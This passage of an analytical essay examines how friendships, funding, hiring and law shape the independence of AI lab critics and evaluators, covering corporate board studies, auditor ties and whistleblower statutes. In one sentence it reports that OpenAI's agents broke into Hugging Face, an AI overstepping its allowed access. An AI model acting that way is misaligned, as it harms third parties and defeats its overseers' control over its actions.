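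Strict rules can also deter good people from becoming regulators. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found some of the clearest favouritism, caution that their results alone don't justify restricting where examiners work next. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people and make them work harder. Agencies already struggle to keep staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88% of people who became banking regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should depend on the agency and the person's new role, which is sensible given how much the results vary.

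Some regulators rotate staff to limit the ties that form on the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants and limits how long they stay at one site, and bank supervisors rotate the examiners in charge of large banks. An inspector who sees the same engineers every day may learn things that no report contains, but may also come to share their view of what is normal. Rotation interrupts both processes. The studies above did not test rotation, so they can't show whether the gain in independence is worth the loss of local knowledge. An organisation that evaluates AI models could also rotate the staff who work with each lab, and could keep some of the knowledge by having the old and new evaluators work together on one model before the handover.

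### AI labs and government institutes

Governments that want to test advanced AI need people who understand it, and many of those people have worked at labs. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior posts. The American institute hired Paul Christiano, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later took a job at Anthropic.

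*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the American, British and Japanese institutes as technical bodies without regulatory powers, so they could not fine a lab or block a model. Such an institute has fewer favours to trade than a patent office, but it depends more on the labs' goodwill. According to the study, some analysts worried that the institutes' "productively close" relationship with industry might affect their impartiality.

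The case for hiring from labs is strongest where tacit knowledge matters. Someone who has run a lab's safety tests knows what a rushed test looks like and which questions to ask. The study of SEC accountants suggests that she may ask fewer of those questions when she reviews her former lab. No study seems to have checked whether this happens at AI institutes, and a reliable comparison would be difficult with so few staff and labs.

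In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost a government job because of his lab background. The Commerce Department had chosen him to lead the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but replaced him while he was still settling in. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that a department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns used to work for Anthropic.

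If the Post's account is right, the objection concerned one company. Burns had left two competing labs, so a critic could have suspected him of favouring or resenting either. Barring him from decisions about both for a few years would have dealt with much of the conflict of interest, but would also have left the head of the centre unable to rule on two of the most important labs.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July, as Mills reported, and the director of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also been reporting informally to a White House office,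 which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Keeping lab alumni out of the top job did not protect the centre from other kinds of pressure.

Labs recruit from government as well. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* reports that a policy official from Donald Trump's first administration joined Anthropic's board while the company was expanding its lobbying. The official could bring knowledge of how government works, valuable contacts, or both. The research on Japan and on former congressional staff suggests outsiders shouldn't assume he brings only knowledge.

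### How far this applies to critics

A critic outside government usually can't grant a lab a licence or drop a case against it, so the lab has less to gain from winning him over than a law firm has from a friendly patent examiner. There are also many critics, so if one goes quiet, another can make the same argument, whereas each patent application has a single examiner. Having many critics helps less when one of them has heard something in confidence from a friend, because he may be the only outsider who knows.

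An outside critic may still want something from the lab. A researcher might hope for a job there, an evaluator needs early access to models, and a non-profit may depend on donors who have invested in a lab. The patent study suggests this could affect their judgement, because examiners favoured firms that might hire them as well as the firm that did. There are so few frontier labs that a young safety researcher could see every one of them as a possible employer.

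The hope of a job could also make a critic more rigorous. A lab that needs security experts may well want to hire someone who has found a serious flaw in its model, but it has less reason to hire someone who has shown that its managers ignored the flaw. The hope of a job may therefore encourage technical criticism and discourage criticism of how the lab is run. No study seems to have tested this, but researchers could compare what evaluators published before and after applying to a lab, if enough of them agreed to disclose their applications.

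The finding about SEC accountants probably transfers best to AI labs, because it doesn't depend on legal power or an obvious reward. A former lab employee who now criticises or evaluates labs may trust his old team's methods for the same reason that an accountant trusts her old firm's audits. People who resign in protest are a likely exception, and may trust those methods too little.

Organisations can adopt their own cooling-off periods, though nobody can impose one on a private critic. An evaluation group could bar new staff from evaluating their former lab's models for three to five years, or let them advise on what to look for while a colleague makes the judgement. The colleague would benefit from the new staff member's experience and could ask questions that person might skip.

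## How friendship changes the judgement of the person who watches

Someone who used to work at a lab may trust its methods out of habit, while a friend of its staff has reason to be gentle because he wants to stay friends. Economists have studied this problem on company boards, where directors often know the executives they oversee. They begin their models with an argument in favour of friendship, which is that people tell more to an overseer who is unlikely to use what they say against them.

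### Why a chief executive tells a friendly board more

Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, modelled a board that advises the chief executive but can also overrule him. He likes advice and dislikes losing control. The board does both jobs better when it knows more, and it depends largely on him for information. In the model, he tells the board what he knows if

V − v ≥ I × v × (b − v)

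V is the uncertainty about the best project when the board knows too little to help, and v is the smaller uncertainty that remains after an informed board advises him. The left side is therefore his gain from advice. On the right, I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and b is the value he places on control. The probability that the board takes over the decision rises by I × v when it is informed. If it takes over, he loses b − v, because he gives up control but gets a better-informed decision. If b is large enough, there is a level of independence above which he tells the board nothing.

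This example applies the idea to a lab, with invented numbers. An insider gains 3 from discussing a problem with a monitor who can advise her, but loses 10 if he acts on what she says. If he acts with probability t, she expects to lose 10t, so she tells him only if t is at most 0.3. The table shows the share of problems he acts on. In the third column, he discovers half of the problems himself, and she decides only whether to tell him about the others.

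| Chance that he acts on a problem he knows about | He depends on her entirely | He finds half himself | He has a right to the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

A monitor who depends on her for information does best at 30% toughness and loses everything if he is slightly tougher. One who can find half of the problems himself should be as tough as possible, and one with a right to the information has no such limit on his toughness. Adams and Ferreira likewise found that shareholders should choose either a fully independent board or one just friendly enough to keep the chief executive talking. They warn that making boards more independent is not enough to improve oversight unless boards also get better access to information.

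The model fits an insider discussing her own team's shortcuts. It fits a worried employee less well, because she may want the critic to act against the lab and fear only that he will expose her. She would tell a friend just as much if he protected her identity but judged her employer harshly.

### When a hostile board is better

*Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) defines friendliness as a shared preference. In the model, the chief executive wants to invest more than is good for shareholders, and a friendly board also wants to invest a little too much.

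Suppose the ideal investment is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the chief executive has a forecast that is right 90% of the time. The best investment is then 0.1 after a low forecast and 0.9 after a high one, but he always wants to invest 0.5 more than that. After a low forecast he wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, so he would tell a board that believed him that the forecast was high. An unbiased board expects this, so it ignores him and invests 0.5. A board that likes to overinvest by 0.1 would invest 0.2 if he reported a low forecast and 1.0 if he reported a high one. Both are equally far from the 0.6 he wants after a low forecast, so he no longer gains by lying.

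By the researchers' formula for a project's value, the unbiased board earns 0.125 on average and the friendly one 0.2. An unbiased board that knew the forecast would earn 0.205, so the friendly board gains 0.08 from learning the forecast and loses 0.005 to its bias.

An unbiased board could also earn 0.2 by promising to invest 0.2 after a low report and 1.0 after a high one, if he believed the promise. A critic can similarly agree terms before an insider speaks, such as publishing nothing without her consent. A reliable promise may therefore replace some of the trust that comes from friendship, even if the critic doesn't share her outlook.

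The case for a friendly board is weaker when the board can investigate for itself, because directors who disagree with the chief executive have more reason to do so. *Biased Boards*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, advises shareholders to lean towards a friendly board if the chief executive is well informed and a hostile one if he isn't. Its extreme example of hostility is the OpenAI board's brief dismissal of Sam Altman, though it isn't clear that those directors did the investigating that the paper's model predicts.

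A friendly critic may learn more about unreleased models, because lab staff know far more about them than outsiders do. A hostile critic may do better with published models, which he can test himself. In both theories, shareholders choose how friendly the board should be, but nobody chooses this for the critics of AI labs, and their friendships may make them much gentler than would be useful.

### Directors who know the chief executive

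Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. A director is usually considered independent if he has no financial or family connection to the company or its chief executive. Hwang and Kim also looked for social connections to the chief executive, such as a shared university, home region or period of military service. Independent directors had a majority on 87% of boards by the usual definition, but on only 62% when social connections were also considered.

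Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives an average of $3.3 million a year less than other boards did, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Those executives' pay and jobs also depended more on results. The extra pay at the other companies was associated with worse performance later, which we wouldn't expect if they paid more because they were complicated and needed both a friendly board and an expensive boss.

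In 2000, ten of the 13 directors of the drug distributor Cardinal Health counted as independent under the usual definition, but only five passed the stricter test. One of the five who failed came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given his son a job.

Powerful chief executives may also choose directors they know, so a social tie could be a symptom of weak oversight rather than its cause. Fracassi and Tate (2012), in *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, therefore looked at what happened when directors died or retired, which seldom has much to do with a company's recent results. In data covering 2,083 American companies, a company's value rose when it lost a director with ties to the chief executive, and the change was significantly better than when it lost a director without them. The harm from ties was greatest where shareholders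 had weak rights, so other checks can partly make up for a friendly board.

However, Westphal (1999) surveyed 243 chief executives and 564 outside directors for *Collaboration in the boardroom* and found that social ties between them could improve a company's performance by leading the chief executive to seek the directors' advice more often.

Schmidt (2009), in *Costs and benefits of "friendly" boards during mergers and acquisitions*, studied how social ties between chief executives and directors affected the buyer's return in 7,154 mergers, measured by the change in its share price when it announced the deal. Ties included belonging to the same club or charity. They raised the return by 1.91 percentage points at companies with an above-average need for advice, such as those with an inexperienced chief executive. They lowered it by 1.38 points at companies with an above-average need for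 supervision, such as those with a lot of spare cash and few outside monitors. Overall, buyers with ties gained 0.15% and buyers without them gained 0.81%.

When an outside critic both advises and supervises a lab, friendship with its staff probably improves the advice, such as help designing a better test. But it is likely to harm the supervision, which involves deciding whether the lab's tests were good enough.

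### Friends below the top

An outside critic is more likely to know an engineer or a safety researcher than the chief executive. Udi Hoitash and Anahit Mkrtchyan provide the best evidence on ties like these, summarised in *Directors’ Ties to Non-CEO Executives* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). They looked for directors who had worked with a non-CEO executive of the company at a different firm, or who sat with one on another company's board. From 2001 to 2015, 24% of companies had at least one such tie.

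These boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance and less likely to approve acquisitions that lost shareholders a lot of money. When a director knew the chief financial officer, the company was less likely to have to correct its accounts or be sued over them. The effect was stronger where a powerful chief executive might have pressed the chief financial officer to manipulate the figures. Companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to appoint directors with these ties, perhaps because those executives didn't want the board to have another source of information.

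This is encouraging for critics with friends on a lab's staff, although the directors could act on what they heard and most critics can't. The study also leaves open whether directors went easy on the executives they knew. A critic whose friends work on a lab's safety team might judge its chief executive harshly and still judge the safety tests too leniently. He might also adopt a friend's grievance against her manager without hearing the manager's side.

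### Auditors and their old universities

Auditors resemble AI evaluators more closely than directors do, because they examine a company from outside and publish an opinion. *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan, Su and colleagues, 2016) found that Chinese auditors gave more favourable opinions to companies whose executives had attended the auditor's university, especially companies in financial distress. These companies were more likely to have to revise their profits downward later, which suggests that the favourable opinions did not simply reflect better knowledge of the companies. The auditors also earned higher fees. *Do Alumni Relationships between Executive Directors and Auditors Matter for Financial Reporting* (Wang, Chen and Zhang) linked similar ties to more earnings manipulation in Chinese data from 2009 to 2019.

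A second Chinese study concerned auditors' ties to the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its auditors. In *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit*, He, Pittman and colleagues estimated that such ties made auditors about 33% less likely to issue an opinion that flags a problem, although a tie could also help an auditor stand up to management. Later corrections and official penalties also pointed to worse audits. Auditors and committee members are supposed to check each other's work, and may have done so less carefully because they trusted each other. Friendships between AI evaluators and the officials or funders who rely on their reports could have the same effect, even if none of them knows anyone at the lab.

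These results may not apply everywhere. He and colleagues cite a Korean study in which social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with better accounts. According to *Guanxi and Auditing*, a CUHK Business School summary by one of the researchers, China has weak law enforcement and a business culture that relies heavily on personal relationships. School ties did less harm there when the audit firm was large or far from its client. Large firms presumably have more reputation to lose.

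### Households and money in AI safety

The best-documented personal ties in AI safety are the household ones that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) disclosed with its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, later married Daniela Amodei, who is now president of Anthropic. He stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.

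Open Philanthropy also became a major funder of outside safety research, giving the field more than $580 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Much of the future funding may come from the labs' founders and staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that investors valued the company at $965 billion in mid-2026. Many of its employees also plan to donate, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organisations likely to distribute the new money.

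Some of that money could reach groups that investigate labs. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out. This doesn't show that Redwood's investigation was biased, and the direction of any bias isn't obvious. Coefficient Giving's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so a sceptic might expect a group he funds to be too hard on OpenAI and too soft on Anthropic.

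### Do critics go easy on their friends?

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, one of the bluntest early complaints, the blogger Ben Hoffman accused Open Philanthropy of using its 2017 grant to "buy a seat" on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky. He also thought OpenAI was drawing attention and money away from research on controlling superintelligence. Open Philanthropy might accept part of Hoffman's description, since it openly wanted a role in OpenAI's governance. The disagreement is about whether Karnofsky, its director, could influence OpenAI without adopting its outlook.

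The wider charge is that evaluators and campaigners soften what they write about labs where they have friends or whose staff might fund them. This does not require threats. If many donors work at labs, and donors prefer groups whose approach they find sensible, groups that want to work with labs will tend to grow faster than groups that want to stop the labs.

Defenders reply that people in AI safety argue fiercely and in public with those they know well, as Yoshua Bengio did in his letter urging researchers he had trained to leave the labs. Funders also criticise the groups they support. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute $3.75 million after stating "strong reservations" about its research agenda. But that took little courage, because a funder loses nothing by criticising a group that needs its money.

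METR is a better test because several of its researchers came from labs and it depends on labs for access. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR pointed out that Anthropic had based its judgement of one model's risk mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, an embarrassing point to publish about a company whose cooperation METR needs. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that the labs involved had no right to approve the report, though they had held that right over some earlier ones. It also acknowledged that it had not designed the exercise to provide "robust accountability".

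Examples like these show that friendship and dependence don't always silence critics, but not how often critics hold back, because only published criticism is visible. Suppose that evaluators make 100 findings about a lab, 30 of them unfavourable, and publish 90% of the favourable ones but only half of the unfavourable ones. Readers will see 78 findings, of which 15 (19%) are unfavourable. The lab will look better than it should, even if every published finding is accurate and some are harsh.

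Self-censorship may also feel like tact. In the experiments on punishing friends, people preferred to confront someone close to them directly. A critic may similarly tell a friend in private that her team's test was poor. The team may then fix the test faster than if he had written an article, but other labs won't learn from the mistake, and the public won't know how often the team makes mistakes.

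### How to measure the effect

No study seems to have measured whether friendships with lab staff change what AI critics write. Researchers could use Fracassi and Tate's method to check whether a critic becomes harsher about a lab after a friend there leaves for unrelated reasons, such as a partner's job in another city. Critics would need to disclose their friendships in confidence, and there may be too few such departures to measure an effect.

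Comparing real evaluations would also be hard because there are so few of them. If reviewers without ties caught half of all serious problems and reviewers with ties caught 35%, a study would need about 170 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The handful of frontier labs each publish only a few major safety reports a year.

An experiment would be more practical. Researchers could write a realistic safety report with several serious gaps and give it to volunteers from evaluation groups. Half would read that it came from a lab where they had friends, and half that it came from another lab. If the first half found fewer gaps, or described the same gaps more gently, friendship or trust in that lab would be a likely reason. The volunteers might be more careful than usual because they knew someone was studying them, so the experiment could understate the effect.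 An anonymous survey could also ask critics whether they had dropped or softened a criticism in the past year, and why.

### Declaring a friendship

Disclosing a friendship can backfire, though it seems an obvious remedy. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Will Disclosure of Friendship Ties Between Directors and CEOs Yield Perverse Effects?*, asked 56 experienced directors to imagine sitting on the board of a biotech company. Its profits were about to fall just short of the level needed for the chief executive's bonus. The directors could close the gap by cutting research spending by about $10 million, at some risk to the company's future. Accounting Today reports the results in *Disclosure of CEO-Director Ties Not Always Beneficial*.

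| What the directors imagined | Average cut to research | Share willing to cut $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| No friendship with the chief executive | $3.53 million | 6% |
| A friendship that they had not disclosed | $5.83 million | 28% |
| A friendship that they had disclosed | $9.71 million | 62% |

According to The Conference Board's *There Are Risks in Having the CEO's Pals on the Board* (2014), the researchers think that disclosure gave directors a moral licence to favour their friend. In a second experiment, people playing shareholders were also more likely to accept the cuts when they knew about the friendship, although disclosure should have made them more suspicious.

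The groups had only about 19 directors each, and a later experiment complicates the result. *Director Friendships With The CEO* (Norman, Rose and colleagues, 2020) found that directors of non-profits did less to favour a chief executive who was a friend than one who wasn't, and that disclosing the friendship did not make them more willing to help. Non-profit directors who had also sat on company boards behaved like the company directors. Many AI critics work at non-profits, so they may better resist the temptation to favour friends, but some of them came from companies.

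Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* cites the privacy of staff and grantees, among other reasons. Grantmakers still have to tell the people who approve their grants about these relationships. The funder argues that avoiding every personal connection would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

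Publicly disclosing a friendship can also expose a critic's source inside a lab. If a critic says he has a close friend on a lab's testing team and then writes about the lab's tests, the lab will know whom to suspect. He could instead tell an editor or a colleague about the friendship, who could check his draft for signs of favouritism. This protects the friend, but readers have to trust whoever checked the draft.

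### Letting someone else decide

Internal disclosure is most useful when someone can act on it. Under Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, grantmakers update their lists of relationships at least once a year, and the legal team decides which ones matter. The team can require an independent reviewer or make the grantmaker withdraw from the decision. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* still says that many staff have "close personal ties" to organisations that benefit from its work. Outsiders can't tell how often these ties have led anyone to withdraw.

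Recusal, or withdrawing from a review, is harder in a small field. If an evaluation group has three qualified reviewers and each has a 60% chance of having a close friend at a given lab, there is a 22% chance that all three do. The chance would be higher if the reviewers had friends in common.

Replacing the reviewer who has a friend at the lab also means losing useful knowledge. She could still advise her replacement, as a former lab employee might. Adams and Ferreira analysed a similar arrangement, common in parts of Europe, in which one board advises the chief executive and another supervises him. In their model, he speaks openly to the advisers only because they don't repeat what he says to the supervisors. An insider who knows that her friend will pass everything to a strict colleague may be as guarded with the friend as with the colleague. An evaluation group could let the reviewer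 pass on general knowledge, such as which tests are easy to rush, and keep her friend's confidences to herself. The colleague would then judge more fairly than the reviewer, but with less information.

### Paying the people who watch

Recusal can't remove a financial interest that everyone in an organisation shares. If the organisation's salaries depend on donors from one lab, even a colleague with no friends there has a reason to avoid offending the donors. An organisation could limit how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in any one lab. It could also ask for multi-year grants that donors can't cancel over a critical report.

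Donors could still decline to renew a grant, and an organisation that refuses their money may have to shrink. Funding from governments or foundations with no stake in AI would help, though officials have interests of their own. Even well-funded evaluators would depend on a lab's goodwill if the lab could refuse them access. A right to see the lab's test records would let them write a harsh report without worrying that its staff would stop speaking to them.

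## What contracts, leak rules and the law allow an insider to tell a friend

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests new models at an AI lab. In its published safety framework, the lab promises that before each major release, staff will check whether the model can carry out a cyberattack on its own. Managers release the latest model without that check. Over dinner, the engineer tells a friend who works at an AI safety nonprofit.

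An insider's contract almost certainly forbids her from sharing confidential information with a friend, and no American whistleblower law protects her just because the person she tells is a friend or a critic. She would be in a better legal position if the friend were also a lawyer, a state official or, under New York law, a legislator's assistant.

### What she signed

AI companies normally ask new staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which tend to cover almost everything non-public about the work. An engineer who tells a friend something non-public over dinner has probably broken hers, and the lab could dismiss her for it. It could also sue her, though it would struggle to show that one remark had cost it money.

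Her friend signed nothing, but trade secret law can still apply to him. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers information that has economic value because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect. Someone who discloses a trade secret can be liable if he knows, or should know, that it came from a person with a duty to keep it secret. A competitor could do little with the fact that a lab skipped a test but might learn a lot from the test itself, so the friend is much safer repeating that fact than passing on a copy of the test.

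The same law allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the friend is a lawyer and she asks him for legal advice about the skipped test, this exception protects her from a trade secret claim, but it doesn't expressly stop the lab from firing her.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

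In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former staff from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

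A non-disparagement agreement can forbid sharing opinions as well as secrets. Under OpenAI's old terms, a former engineer who told her friend that the company's testing was sloppy could have broken her agreement even if she relied only on published reports. After OpenAI changed the terms, she could give that opinion but still had to keep confidential information secret.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk, support open criticism that respected trade secrets, and provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent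 organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after such channels had failed.

The friend's nonprofit might have qualified as that independent organisation, but the state laws passed since then do not list such an organisation as a protected recipient.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* judged that the signatories had offered little evidence of wrongdoing. It found only one specific complaint about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in the accompanying news coverage, but acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Such letters are hard to assess because signatories who can't legally share details may write much the same thing as those who have none.

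### Leopold Aschenbrenner and his three readers

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, reportedly for leaking. His case is probably the closest public parallel to the engineer's.

Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said he had written a document about the safety and security measures AI companies would need in future, and had shared it with three outside researchers for comments. He had checked it for sensitive material, he said, and such sharing was common at OpenAI. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he thought OpenAI had already discussed publicly.

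He believed the real reason OpenAI fired him was an earlier memo, in which he called its protection against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". After a security incident, he had shared the memo with some of the directors and received a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI rejects this. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of OpenAI's security. The document would help settle whether he leaked anything important, but it isn't public.

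If OpenAI's account is right, sharing a document with three researchers was enough to get Aschenbrenner fired. If his is right, sharing it gave the company an excuse to punish him for complaining to the board. Either way, an insider who intends to make a formal complaint takes an extra risk by discussing it with outsiders first.

Labs have since made such conversations harder. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about some projects to approved staff, who had to check that a colleague was on the same project before discussing it in a shared office. It had also introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and kept some of its technology on computers isolated from the internet. The company reportedly tightened its rules faster after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a competing model in January that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own.

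Restrictions like these leave fewer people who could tell a friend about a problem, and they make it easier to find the one who did. If only five people know about a skipped test, managers can question all of them in a morning, which would be much harder with 60.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 bears most directly on the engineer because she works in the state. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The table compares it with other laws and one federal proposal.

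| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who counts as a recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and the general labour code | Employees, but only risk staff for dangers that break no law | Breaches of law; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with power to investigate; other government agencies for breaches of law |
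| New York: general whistleblower law | Current and former employees; individual contractors | Breaches of law; a substantial and specific public danger | Supervisors and public bodies, including legislators and their staff |
| Illinois: SB 315, from January 2027 | Covered employees | Breaches of the AI law; a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Much the same as SB 53, plus the state agency that administers the law |
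| European Union: Whistleblower Directive | Current and former workers, contractors and others; some relatives and helpers | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities; the public under certain conditions |
| US Congress: AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Current and former employees; contractors | Breaches of law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |

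The engineer has a good case in California if she reports to a government agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a large developer breaks state law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, and that any employee may report this to an agency. Her lab promised the test in its framework. If it had promised only to "consider" testing, there might be no breach to report.

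She would then have to rely on SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that don't break the law, which covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. As a tester, she probably qualifies, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. The definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* requires a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. But the engineer doesn't know whether the model is dangerous, because the lab skipped the test that would have shown this.

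The statute, as published by FindLaw, bars a developer from using a contract to prevent protected reports, so her confidentiality agreement can't lawfully block a call to the Attorney General. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. But the protected recipients don't include her friend, journalists, campaign groups or outside evaluators. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when there is imminent danger, and that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress.

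SB 53 turned many failures of safety practice into breaches of law, which any employee may report under California's general whistleblower law. A critic of SB 53 told the San Francisco Public Press in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers had "winnowed down" its protection to certain staff and certain catastrophic threats. That is a fair description of its provisions on catastrophic risk, but it understates how much the general law adds.

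New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's general law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, offers some protection. It defines a public body to include Congress, state legislatures and "any member or employee thereof". If the engineer worked in New York, she might be protected for telling a friend on a state senator's staff, but would not be for telling a friend at a nonprofit.

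She would usually have to raise the problem with a supervisor first and allow a reasonable time to correct it, unless she reasonably believed that the supervisor already knew and wouldn't act. That exception may well apply when managers made the decision themselves. The same law protects employees who refuse to take part in a dangerous practice, so it might have covered a refusal to approve the release.

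The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text of SB 315, a version from before the bill became law, uses much of the same wording as California's law. It would fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework. It would also let any member of the public, including her friend, report a critical safety incident to the state, though officials would have to review only the reports from developers. California has a similar mechanism for the public. However, a skipped test is not itself an incident, so the friend would have little to report unless the model had already caused serious harm or deceived its developer in a dangerous way.

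European law comes closest to protecting disclosure to outside critics. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects someone who makes information public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if she reasonably believes the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger. It also protects her if she has good reason to expect retaliation for reporting to the authorities, or thinks they are unlikely to deal with the problem. In those circumstances, an insider could go to a journalist. But a confidential chat with a friend is not a public disclosure. An engineer employed in California might also find it hard to use European protection against her employer.

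In May 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the US Congress had not passed by early December 2026. The bill would help insiders in states with weak laws and protect contractors, whom California's law leaves out. It would add members of Congress to the people an insider can tell with legal protection, but would not add friends, critics or journalists.

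### Telling the friend and the government

Whistleblower law might protect the engineer for reporting to the Attorney General but not for talking to a friend over dinner. If she did both and the lab dismissed her, it could say it did so because of the dinner conversation.

California law makes that argument difficult to win. Once the engineer shows that her official report probably contributed to her dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the lab routinely ignored gossip about skipped tests but fired her a week after her report, a court might not believe its explanation. The lab would have a much better chance of winning if she had given her friend a confidential document and it had dismissed others for similar leaks.

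An insider can reduce the risk by making her official report before she talks to anyone outside the lab, or by discussing only public facts and her legal options with her friend. But she may need her friend's encouragement most before she reports, so reporting first isn't always practical.

Legal protection also doesn't guarantee freedom from retaliation, which is common against known whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's labour commissioner can fine a lab no more than $10,000 for it. A successful lawsuit could cost the lab considerably more, but it might take the engineer years.

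The law protects the friend even less. If his nonprofit tests models with the lab's permission, and the lab withdraws its access after he asks about the skipped test, SB 53 does not protect him, because it doesn't cover retaliation against outside evaluators. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended "safe harbors for third-party evaluators" a few months before the law passed. The Institute for Law & AI also criticises California for not protecting family members, since in many Bay Area couples both partners work in AI. European law protects some relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation at work, which might help a spouse at the same lab.

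### When a company asks for the friend's messages

During its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an October 2025 count by NBC News. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that had campaigned for SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with demands for documents from him and Encode. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

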